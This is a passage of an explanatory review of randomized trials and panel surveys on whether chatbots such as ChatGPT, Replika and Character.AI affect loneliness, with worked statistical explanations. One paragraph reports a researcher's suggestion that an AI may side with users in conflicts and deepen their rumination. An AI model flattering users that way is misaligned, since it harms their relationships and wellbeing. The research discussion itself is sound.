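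Students may have shown Sam less empathy for a simpler reason, one that doesn't depend on the rater. A fellow student has bad days, failed quizzes and difficult roommates, whereas Sam, which never claimed to be human, had no such troubles to sympathise with. The study also did not randomly assign how much empathy students gave, so the analysis can only suggest why the human partners did better.

### More than a stranger

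Li told Hepburn that the human partners were "not technically purely strangers", although several headlines used the phrase "texting with a stranger". They attended the same university, had started in the same semester and had already met in person. A partner could complain about the same lecture or suggest going to it together.

The researchers suggest that some students might have had the chance to join a study session or a volleyball team through their partner. Forbes reports that such meetings happened, but in the passage Freeland Fisher quotes, the researchers only raise the possibility. Either way, the experiment compared Sam with a combination of daily texts, a face-to-face introduction, and a person who lived nearby and could become a friend.

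The introduction and the chance to meet are a flaw if the question is whether messages from a person relieve loneliness more than similar messages from a chatbot, because the introduction or a shared lunch may have caused the improvement. But for a student deciding how to spend her evenings, the chance of lunch is one of the main advantages of texting a person. Pairing students from distant universities, who could never meet, would help separate the effect of the messages from the effect of meeting. If those students also became less lonely, that would be stronger evidence that the conversations themselves helped.

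Forbes proposes making the comparison fairer by giving Sam information about courses and campus events. This might well improve its conversation. Sam could also recommend the volleyball team, which could help a student who then went, though she would have to go without knowing anyone there.

A newer model might do better too, since GPT-4o mini was small even for its time. But Sam already scored above the human partners for empathy and engagement, so if those ratings are reliable, making Sam more eloquent may not change much. It would be more interesting to test a chatbot that took more initiative or encouraged its users to seek out other people.

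The students were also not very lonely at the start. Their average score of about 2 corresponds to feeling lonely "rarely", and the Forbes columnist argues that loneliness at university tends to set in during the second or third year, once the excitement has worn off. Those with a human partner did become less lonely, so the students had some room to improve. But the result may not carry over to people who are severely lonely or who have few chances to meet anyone. Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that students have many opportunities for social contact, and that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

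### When people choose for themselves

A small Polish study gives weak evidence that lonelier people may be more drawn to chatbots. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* (Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues, 2026), 19 psychology students in Warsaw chose between talking to ChatGPT and talking to a psychologist. Those who chose ChatGPT discussed loneliness with it for 15 to 30 minutes a day over six days and kept diaries.

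In the paper, the nine students in the chatbot group had an average loneliness score of 6.69 before their conversations began, and the ten in the psychologist group had 3.66, on a scale from 0 to 11. The gap existed because lonelier students happened to choose the chatbot, though someone skimming the abstract could mistake it for evidence that the psychologist helped much more.

Li and her colleagues avoided this problem by assigning partners at random. Trylińska-Tekielska and colleagues studied 19 people, so even the conclusion that lonelier students prefer chatbots is shaky, and they treat it as an idea for a larger study.

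The diaries give a better idea of why someone might make that choice. Students described the chatbot as a safe place to talk without being judged, and some felt better for a while. But many found it formulaic or felt that it suddenly lost its "personality", and they clearly preferred a human for deeper problems.

### No evidence of harm

Some coverage of the British Columbia experiment went well beyond its findings. The Star quoted Li in *Lonely?* (2026), under a headline stating that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a loneliness researcher who cited the experiment while warning that AI is about to make the loneliness epidemic worse.

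This study doesn't support such warnings, though others may. Loneliness among Sam's users fell slightly, by about as much as in the journal group, and their negative mood eased. According to UBC, the researchers caution that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. A chatbot could still do harm by taking time away from friends, but a trial in which people had to send one message a day is poorly suited to detecting that.

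Forbes objects to a different exaggeration, that humans always beat AI at relieving loneliness. The objection is fair, because the experiment tested one chatbot and one kind of human partner at a single Canadian university for two weeks. But it would be just as wrong to call the result a draw because of these limits. The column comes close to doing so when it awards the AI "a point" for receiving as many messages as the human partners and another for making students feel equally close. Those findings are worth knowing, but the study set out to measure loneliness, which the human partners relieved more than the chatbot did.

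### Arranging an introduction

In Freeland Fisher's view, the human partners did well partly because the researchers had brought them together, required them to keep in touch and sent reminders. Most students would never text an unfamiliar classmate every day for two weeks on their own initiative. The sociologist Mario Luis Small calls such deliberate introductions "purposive brokerage", and Freeland Fisher argues that schools, employers and neighbourhoods do far too little of it.

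The experiment can't show how much the arrangement mattered, because it had no group of students whom the researchers introduced and then left alone. But a university could copy the whole arrangement without knowing which part worked, by pairing up willing first-year students, having them meet once and reminding them to text each evening. For students like these, the trial supports that policy more directly than it supports any general claim about people and machines, because the researchers tested almost exactly that policy.

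Pairing people would also be cheap and could help two people at once. Finding partners is harder for people who are not surrounded by others in the same position. A university has thousands of new students who arrive in the same week and mostly want to make friends, but a widower in a small town may have no obvious counterpart. Dunn thinks a chatbot might be more useful for someone like him.

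## Trials that had people use chatbots for weeks, or stop using them

In the University of British Columbia (UBC) experiment, students who texted with a chatbot for two weeks ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal. Four other randomized trials lasted two to four weeks, and their results appear to conflict. In one, loneliness rose when people talked to an AI every day, and in another it hardly changed. In a third, people became less lonely when they gave up AI. The fourth compared different ways of using ChatGPT. Of these five trials, only the UBC experiment included a group with a human partner, so the other four can show whether chatbots help or harm but not whether a person would have done better.

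### Four weeks of personal conversations in France

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, and found that this made them lonelier. The participants also became less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often.

The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov. A survey company recruited them from its online panel, and its software randomly assigned half of them to have the conversations. Under the instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire*, people could use ChatGPT, Claude or any similar assistant, and talk about their day, feelings, goals or worries for as long or as briefly as they liked. Anyone new to AI could watch a short video first. The researchers never saw the conversations.

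The control group went on using AI as usual, which for some people already included personal conversations. The trial therefore compares more of these conversations with fewer, rather than a chatbot with no chatbot. Both groups had to record each day whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters. Keeping this record might affect how lonely people feel, so it was sensible to have both groups do it.

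Everyone answered the same questions at the start and about four weeks later. The researchers measured loneliness with the three UCLA questions and a single question on a scale from 0 to 10. To measure social isolation, they asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days, and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside their household. The final loneliness questions covered the previous two weeks, so the answers should reflect more than the mood right after a chat, which De Freitas and his colleagues measured. Osmonbekov reports that people in the chatbot group were lonelier and more isolated, and spent less time with friends and family in person.

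Any harm that Fréget and colleagues report is unlikely to come from searching a long list of outcomes until some turned up, because they named their outcomes beforehand in a written plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They also set out opposing predictions. Putting worries into words might help people feel better, or it might make them dwell on their problems. Feeling better might encourage them to see friends, or an AI might take the place of friends. The plan also includes a correction for testing many outcomes at once, since a few will usually look significant by luck. The correction, the Romano–Wolf procedure, repeatedly reshuffles or resamples the data to see how large the biggest difference in a group of outcomes tends to be when there is no real effect, and a result counts as significant only if it exceeds what luck would usually produce.

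The harm could still be very small. The trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), puts the smallest effect it could reliably detect at 0.06 standard deviations, assuming that 8,000 people finish. The figure is easy to check. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, and with 4,000 people in each group that is

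2.8 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.06.

If the standard deviation on the three-question UCLA scale is 2 points, as assumed earlier, an effect of that size is equivalent to one person in eight raising one answer by one step. A trial this large can detect a rise in loneliness that almost no participant would notice.

### Pleasant conversations, lonelier people

The participants liked their conversations. Osmonbekov writes that people thought the conversation went better than it would have with a human, but the questionnaire has no question comparing the two. People only rated their personal conversations with AI from very unpleasant to very pleasant. The article also says that the chatbot group rated these conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. That comparison is not randomized, because the only people in the control group who could answer were those who had chosen to talk to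 an AI about their lives.

People enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier. Similarly, the students in British Columbia felt close to Sam but did not become less lonely. A high app store rating is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot relieves loneliness.

Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister might describe the quarrel to a chatbot that agrees with her, and then put off the phone call that would have ended it. The researchers asked people who had discussed such conflicts how far the AI took their side, but they had no access to the conversations, so the explanation about rumination is still a guess.

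Lost time is a less convincing explanation. A brief conversation takes a few minutes, which hardly prevents anyone from having dinner with a friend.

The task itself may also have contributed to the loneliness. Participants had to think about their personal lives every day for four weeks, which some of them would not otherwise have done. A third group that wrote privately about the same subjects would have shown whether daily reflection was enough to cause the effect without the AI. The journal writers in British Columbia did not become lonelier, but they wrote only one sentence a day, which involves little reflection.

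### The effect of being asked

Presumably most of the French participants missed some of the 28 days and some gave up in the first week. The main estimate still includes them. It is the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the difference in outcomes between everyone the researchers asked to have the conversations and everyone they did not ask, whatever people then did.

Dropping the people who gave up and comparing only the diligent ones with the control group would undo the random assignment, because diligent people differ from the rest. Someone who talks to an AI about her feelings on all 28 evenings probably has more free evenings than most, and may have been lonelier than average to begin with. Any difference between the groups at the end of the trial could then be due to who was in them rather than to the chatbot.

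There is a better way to estimate what the conversations themselves do. Fréget and colleagues asked both groups on how many days they had talked to an AI about personal matters. Suppose the answers averaged 16 days in the group they asked and 4 in the control group, and that the first group ended up 0.06 standard deviations lonelier. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. The request led to 16 − 4 = 12 extra days of conversation, so each extra day accounts for

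0.06 / 12 = 0.005 standard deviations.

Someone who went from no personal conversations to one every day would then become 28 × 0.005 = 0.14 standard deviations lonelier. In this example, having a personal conversation every day has more than twice the effect of being asked to.

The larger figure depends on two assumptions: that every extra day does the same amount of harm, and that the request affects loneliness only through the conversations it leads to. The second could easily be wrong. A man who keeps meaning to talk to the chatbot about his life, but doesn't, may still spend the month thinking about what he would have told it, which could itself affect his loneliness.

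A doctor deciding whether to recommend daily chats needs the effect of being asked to chat, since patients will ignore some of the advice too. The effect of actually chatting is more useful to someone who already talks to a chatbot every night.

### ChatGPT in three modes, on three kinds of topic

If personal topics were part of the problem in France, people who talk to a chatbot about other things should fare better. An earlier trial partly tests this. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues there and at OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

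Because the design crosses the two choices, the researchers can include everyone who had either mode, whatever they talked about, when they compare text with a neutral voice. Each group then has about 327 people.

The people who had personal conversations ended the month slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, although they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The topics are the likely cause, because they were assigned at random. This fits the French result, but it adds only a little evidence that talking daily about one's own life can leave people lonelier, because the difference was slight and all these people were talking to ChatGPT.

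The finding that drew more attention, reported in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use. The researchers randomized the mode and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this finding does not come from a randomized comparison.

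Comparing heavy users with light users can make a chatbot look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose fifty people score 7 on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale and fifty others score 5. The lonelier group has emptier evenings, so they talk to the chatbot for fifteen minutes a day, while the others talk to it for five. If the chatbot has no effect, the heavy users will still be 2 points lonelier at the end of the month.

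Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, which would remove the difference in this example, but they can't adjust for a break-up in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and keener to talk to the chatbot.

According to MIT Media Lab, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, partly because the trial had no group without a chatbot. For the same reason, even if loneliness fell in all nine groups over the month, it might have fallen without ChatGPT. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, such as five minutes a day for some and forty for others.

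### A companion against word games

Both of these trials used general-purpose assistants, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the companion app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. At Princeton University, they randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants were aged 18 to 72, were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and earned $110 for completing everything. They filled in the full 20-question UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

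Word games are a good comparison for some purposes because they take the same amount of time and also involve reading and typing, but offer no companionship. If Replika's company relieved loneliness, its users should have ended up less lonely than the people who played word games.

Overall, Guingrich and Graziano found that the companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, on people's relationships or on their social health, a broader measure with questions about belonging to a community.

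This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. With about 91 people in each group, the calculation from the French trial gives

2.8 × √(1/91 + 1/92) ≈ 0.41

standard deviations as the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Adjusting for starting scores helps a good deal. If people's loneliness at the start and at the end correlate at 0.8, the figure drops to about 0.25. That is still four times the 0.06 that the French trial was built to find, so Replika could have made people somewhat lonelier, or somewhat less lonely, without anyone being able to tell.

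Within the chatbot group, Guingrich and Graziano did find that people with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, for example by attributing consciousness to it. People who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and on their relationships with family and friends.

"Greater impact" here means a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful. Participants rated the effect on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the impact score is the distance between their rating and 4. For example, a woman who gives a 6 because practising with Replika has made her bolder at parties would get an impact score of 2. A man who gives a 2 because he now cancels plans to stay in with it would get the same score, and the average of their two ratings would be 4. The researchers also calculated a score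 that keeps the direction, but they emphasise the link with the size of the impact.

The researchers also did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike. They propose that a wish for connection leads people to see the chatbot that way, and that this perception leads the chatbot to affect their other relationships. That may be true, but people who take the whole experience more seriously might rate both Replika's humanity and its impact higher, even if neither influences the other. The pattern is therefore better treated as a reason to run another experiment that varies how humanlike the chatbot appears.

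### Two weeks without AI

Experiments that give people a chatbot work well only if the participants don't already use one, and such people are becoming harder to find. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who were used to it. Their 625 participants lived in the United States, had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The treatment group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days, and the control group gave them up for one day.

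A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common AI services. It also looked up each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices, to catch anyone who cheated. The control group gave up AI for one day, which let them feel that they had taken part too. The researchers hoped this would make people less likely to guess the study's purpose or drop out.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect might be twice as large or close to zero. The researchers planned for a sample that could detect an effect of 0.3. When a sample is too small to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because lower estimates would not have been significant. This is a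 reason to expect a smaller effect if the trial is repeated.

In the main surveys, the treatment group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10). They reported more interactions in short daily surveys too, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The evidence on time spent socializing is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The increase was not statistically significant when averaged over the two weeks, though it grew significantly from day to day. The treatment group did not work any less.

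Neither emotional state nor general well-being improved significantly, so the benefit seems to have been limited to people's social lives. Sam, by contrast, reduced students' negative mood but not their loneliness.

At the end, the researchers asked the treatment group how their social interactions had changed. Of those who answered, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or brainstorming with a colleague. More people (19%) described seeking out company or staying longer in conversations. Others said they felt more present or had more free time.

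Zhao and colleagues interpret this as displacement, the hypothesis that chatbots take time and attention away from contact with people. But if AI mainly took up time, those who spent the most time on it each day should have gained the most from stopping, and they didn't. The benefit depended instead on how long people had had a ChatGPT account. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, which would explain this, though long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

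### Two weeks later

Two weeks after the break ended, loneliness was still lower by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 during the break. The data are as consistent with a constant effect as with a growing one. The earlier estimate is well within the later one's confidence interval of about −0.30 to −0.03. The two are also calculated differently, since the earlier estimate averages several surveys and the later one comes from a single survey.

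After the break, the treatment group reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. In the ChatGPT records that about half of all participants shared, the treatment group had also used it less than before the study, but not significantly less than the control group. So people may have cut down, or they may only have felt that they had. If they did cut down, part of the lasting benefit could come from lower use after the break rather than from the break itself.

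### People who cheated and people who left

Of the 263 people in the treatment group who finished the trial, 214 stayed off AI for the full two weeks, or 81%. The others count as part of the group anyway, because the main estimate is again the effect of being asked. Dividing by the share who complied gives a rough effect of actually doing it:

−0.099 / 0.81 ≈ −0.12.

The −0.12 estimate treats everyone who slipped as if they had never stopped using AI. Someone who sent ChatGPT a single message on day 9 still had nearly the full experience of going without AI, so the estimate may overstate the effect a little. But the 43 people who left the treatment group before the end may not have stayed off AI either. If none of them stayed off it, only 214 of the original 306 complied, or 70%, and the estimate becomes −0.099 / 0.70 ≈ −0.14.

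Some cheating probably also went unnoticed. The extension could detect ChatGPT use on any device, but it could block other assistants only in the browser. The researchers had to rely on participants to report using other assistants' phone apps, and those who admitted it lost an $80 bonus.

Drop-out is a more serious problem. In the treatment group 86% finished, compared with 74% of the control group. Money is a likely reason, since control participants could earn only $5.71 for their one day without AI. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore have differed, even though the groups were alike at the start.

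Dropout from the control group could bias the result in either direction. If the loneliest participants left, those who remained would look less lonely than the full group, and the benefit of giving up AI would seem too small. It would seem too large if those who left were contented people who had other things to do.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with dropout in two ways. Their main model uses all the answers people gave before they left, which works if those answers and other known characteristics account for who left. As a check, they gave more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left, and got similar results. Neither method can correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving, such as a new relationship in the second week.

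For the French trial, Fréget and colleagues planned a harsher test as well. Their main analysis uses everyone who answered both surveys. They intended to check whether the two groups finished at different rates, which had not happened in a pilot with 1,000 people, and to repeat the analysis with average values filled in for missing answers. They also planned to calculate Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, whose 2009 paper on the method appears among the references of *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*

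The idea behind Lee bounds is to assume the worst. Applied to the trial by Zhao and colleagues, it would go roughly like this:

1. More people stayed in the treatment group, so it contains some who would have left if they had been in the control group. Their share is (85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 14%, or about 36 of the 263 people who finished.
2. Nobody knows who these 36 are. First, assume they are the ones whose loneliness fell the most, remove them, and calculate the effect again.
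3. Then assume they are the ones whose loneliness rose the most, remove them instead, and calculate it once more.

Apart from chance, the true effect should lie between the two results. If changes in loneliness follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, removing 14% from one end moves the average by about 0.15. The estimate of −0.10 then becomes a range from about −0.25 to +0.05, which includes zero, so unequal drop-out could in principle account for the whole effect. That would require an extreme pattern of departures, and the researchers found no sign of one in their own check, but a small effect in a trial with unequal drop-out still deserves some caution.

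The French trial is larger, which reduces the effect of chance but not the bias from who stayed, so that bias matters relatively more. If 80% of one group and 78% of the other had finished, the same steps would remove only 2.5% of people, but that would move the average by about 0.04, more than half of the smallest effect the trial could detect.

### What practical use can reveal about companionship

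Most participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT as a tool, so the trial doesn't prove that AI companions make people lonely. Topics related to relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

Such people lose a source of recipes and help with emails when they give up AI, but a widow who talks to her Replika every evening would lose company. She might find company elsewhere, or she might be lonelier. We can't predict which from the trial, because it included hardly anyone like her. It also excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who probably include many of those most attached to it.

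The trial provides evidence on a possible effect that studies of companion chatbots would miss. A man who asks ChatGPT how to fix his bicycle doesn't ask his neighbour. Each question matters little, but he may ask several a day, and some would have turned into a conversation. If this explains the result, an assistant can make people a little lonelier without acting as a friend, and changing how warm it is would not solve the problem.

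The researchers also cannot rule out that social use played some part. Four fifths of participants had used AI socially at some point, and the break stopped both personal and practical conversations. A trial that blocked only one kind of use would separate their effects, but it would be difficult to run because some requests, such as help with an email to an ex-husband, are arguably both.

### Why one trial found harm and another found nothing

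| Trial | People | What they did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | A personal conversation with an AI daily for 28 days | Usual habits | Rose |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Personal topics with ChatGPT for 28 days | Free choice of topic | Slightly higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika for 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
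| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | No AI assistants for 14 days | No AI for one day | Fell by 0.10 standard deviations |

The findings of no significant effect among 183 people and a small harm among 12,365 can both be correct. In a trial the size of the one at Princeton, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.29 standard deviations in each direction, without adjustment for starting scores. If Replika raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would usually not detect it.

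The control groups also differ in a way that could hide the same harm in one trial and reveal it in another. Any daily task from a researcher might, for example, make people 0.04 standard deviations lonelier because it is a chore they do alone, and talking to an AI might add another 0.04. The French control group had no task apart from noting its conversations, so the difference between groups in that trial would be roughly 0.08. In the Princeton trial, the control group had to play word games, so the effect of the chore would cancel out and leave a difference of only 0.04, which is far too small to detect with 183 people.

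The French researchers also steered people towards talking about their feelings and worries, with whichever assistant they liked, whereas the Princeton participants chatted with an app designed for company. De Freitas and his colleagues found that a caring chatbot relieved loneliness far more in fifteen minutes than a cold assistant did, so the French participants may well have got less comfort from their conversations. The French trial is a good test of the advice to talk to ChatGPT about your life, but a poorer test of companion apps.

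In the French pilot, the median score on the three-question loneliness scale was 5, where 3 is the lowest possible. Many participants therefore had little loneliness for a chatbot to relieve, and those who scored 3 could not score any lower. The researchers planned to check whether the effect differed between lonelier and less lonely people. In all four trials, participants also did what researchers assigned rather than choosing for themselves. Someone who seeks out a chatbot in a bad week may respond differently from someone who uses one because a survey company promised a bonus.

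The participants also differed in how much they had used AI before. The French panel included people who had never used generative AI, so for them the trial added a habit. In the American trial, Zhao and colleagues took a habit away from regular users. The results are consistent, in that more AI use went with more loneliness in both trials. But the French trial added personal conversations, while the American trial removed mostly practical ones, so there may well be two separate effects.

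The best available evidence for adults in general is the French trial, which suggests that a daily personal conversation with an AI does not relieve loneliness over several weeks. None of the four trials set out to recruit lonely people who wanted a chatbot companion. Researchers could do so by finding people who are about to sign up for one, giving a random half access straight away, and having the rest wait a month as the control group.

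## Following chatbot users for a year

The trials described so far lasted four weeks at most, but many people talk to chatbots for much longer. Half of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues recruited had already been on the platform for over a year. Researchers can't easily assign people to a year of AI companionship, so they study longer periods by surveying the same people repeatedly and letting them use chatbots as they like.

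Without random assignment, the main difficulty is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots rather than the other way round.

### Which came first

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 people in January and again in May. In January, 700 of them score 4 on the three-question UCLA scale and 300 score 7. Half of the lonelier people use a chatbot for company, compared with one in seven of the others. These are the invented results:

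| Loneliness in January | Chatbot users | Users' average in May | Other people's average in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 of 700 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 150 of 300 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 250 of 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Overall, the users are 1.1 points lonelier than the non-users in May. But most of that gap already existed in January, because lonely people were more likely to be users. Among people who started out equally lonely, users end up 0.2 points lonelier, and only that 0.2-point difference could be an effect of the chatbot.

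The researcher can also turn the question around and ask whether, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones use them more by May. A cross-lagged panel model estimates both links:

loneliness in May = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × loneliness in January

If *b* is positive, chatbot use predicts later loneliness. If *d* is positive, loneliness predicts later chatbot use. Both can be true at once.

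### Shyness and failing marriages

Even if chatbot use comes first, something else may have caused both the use and the loneliness. Two women might both score 5 for loneliness in January, though one is shy and usually scores 6, while the other is outgoing and usually scores 4. By May both are back to their usual scores, so the shy woman's has risen and the outgoing woman's has fallen. If shy people also use chatbots more, chatbot use in January will seem to predict rising loneliness, even if it has no effect. Critics of the standard model have long objected to this kind of bias, and *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* examines the arguments in the model's defence.

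A common solution is to compare each person with their own average. The researcher estimates how lonely each person usually is and how much they usually use chatbots, then tests whether people who used a chatbot more than usual in January were lonelier than usual in May. The shy woman's score of 5 now counts as one point below her norm. This method, called the random-intercept model, needs at least three surveys. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that it adjusts for any stable trait whose influence is constant, even one that nobody measured.

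However, it cannot account for hidden causes that change over time, a limitation that *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* emphasises. A man whose marriage is failing in January may talk to a chatbot more that month, and be much lonelier in May after his wife has moved out. The failing marriage caused both changes, even though his chatbot use increased first and both were unusual for him.

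Comparing people with themselves is therefore useful, but it doesn't settle what causes what. It also isn't always necessary. *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for* notes that experiments comparing different people can still reveal average causal effects.

### Four surveys in four countries

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the British Columbia texting experiment, surveyed adults four times over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. They were 40 on average, much older than the students in the texting experiment.

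Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including companionship, regular social conversations and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use. That is far more than the 4% of Americans who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship, presumably in part because the surveys also counted asking for advice. The study is therefore mostly about adults who occasionally use chatbots for personal matters, rather than devoted users of companion apps.

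Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others during those four months, and the other was a broader measure of social connection. The results differed:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
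| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction made in advance.

The researchers also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up, a new relationship or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that a break-up tended to be followed by lower social connection four months later, but not by more chatbot use. Break-ups are therefore less likely to be a hidden cause of the results, though slower changes, such as a fading friendship or gradual depression, could still be.

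Missing answers add some uncertainty. Of the 2,149 people, 979 answered all four surveys, 466 answered three, and about a third answered only one or two.

### Why it is probably not a spiral

If loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to loneliness, people could in theory become lonelier and lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that the results were "suggestive of a negative feedback loop", but he warned against calling it a spiral, since other things in people's lives could be driving both changes. He said the two effects were small and similar in size.

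If they are small, a spiral would be very weak even if both effects are causal. Suppose each is 0.05, which is an ordinary size for this kind of study. Someone who becomes one standard deviation lonelier would then use chatbots 0.05 standard deviations more after four months. After another four months, that extra use would have made her lonelier by

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 standard deviations.

That is 1/400 of the original change. The average results show no sign of a spiral, though a few vulnerable people could experience one if the effects on them are stronger.

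### Why the two measures may disagree

Dunn's explanation is that one measure changes more easily than the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she said that she would not expect chatbot use to "reshape our whole self-image", and that its effect shows up more in feelings of emotional isolation. For example, a woman who has thought of herself as well connected for twenty years will probably still think so after a few months of confiding in a chatbot instead of her friends, though she may already feel more cut off from them. On this view, the broader measure might take several years to show the same change.

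This is plausible, but a single question measures loneliness imprecisely, and the error can create a link between chatbot use and later loneliness even if chatbots have no effect. When researchers compare people who gave the same answer in January, some of those people were lonelier than others. If lonely people use chatbots more, the heavier users will tend to be those whose January answers understated their loneliness, and they will tend to report more loneliness next time.

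The size of this error is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose people's true loneliness never changes, chatbots have no effect on it, and chatbot use has a correlation of 0.2 with true loneliness. If the question has a reliability of 0.5, answers from two surveys will correlate at 0.5, and chatbot use will correlate with each answer at 0.2 × √0.5 ≈ 0.14. The standard cross-lagged model then gives chatbot use a coefficient of

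(0.14 − 0.5 × 0.14) / (1 − 0.14²) ≈ 0.07.

For a broader scale with a reliability of 0.9, the same calculation gives about 0.02. Even though chatbots have no effect in this example, a researcher could easily find a significant link with the single question and none with the scale, which is the pattern Folk and Dunn report.

True loneliness never changes here, so comparing people with their own average would remove the false link. Folk's phrase "changes in chatbot use" suggests this kind of comparison. But real loneliness goes up and down, and some low periods last longer than four months. The noisy question would understate some of those too, so a weaker form of the problem could remain.

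The two measures may also be consistent, since the true effects could be similar even though only one link was significant. The French trial, in which people became lonelier after a month of personal conversations with an AI, is better evidence that chatbots can cause loneliness, because it assigned those conversations at random.

### A year with Character.AI

Folk and Dunn studied the general public, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed people who already used a companion platform, Character.AI. They surveyed 1,182 American users, whose average age was 30, and 439 of them again about a year later. Participants had to have used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots.

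The researchers distinguished three dimensions of engagement:

- Interaction intensity is how far chatbots had become part of someone's life. The questions covered daily time on Character.AI, the number of chatbots people felt comfortable discussing private matters with, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.
- Companionship use is how far people used or saw chatbots as company. The researchers asked about this directly, and also had a language model classify people's own descriptions of the relationship.
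- Self-disclosure is how easily people opened up to a chatbot. They rated statements such as "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot."

Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure all persisted over the year. The coefficients linking the first survey to the second were 0.42 for intensity, 0.28 for companionship (measured from people's own descriptions) and 0.29 for self-disclosure. People who were above average in the first survey tended to be above average in the second, which can happen even if everyone's use declines. A quarter of those who returned for the second survey, 108 people, had stopped using the chatbots altogether.

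People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 1.95 times the odds of continuing. About three in four users continued, so for someone one standard deviation more intensive, the chance would be roughly 86% instead of 75%.

People who used chatbots intensively at first were also more likely to use them for companionship (β = 0.32) and to open up to them (β = 0.28) a year later. But people who confided more at first did not use chatbots more intensively later. This fits a process in which someone starts with role-play for fun, makes it part of every evening and only then begins to talk about her own life.

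The evidence that seeking companionship leads to heavier use is mixed. People who named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI used it 0.40 standard deviations more intensively a year later. But when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, the link almost vanished (β = 0.03).

### Engagement and well-being

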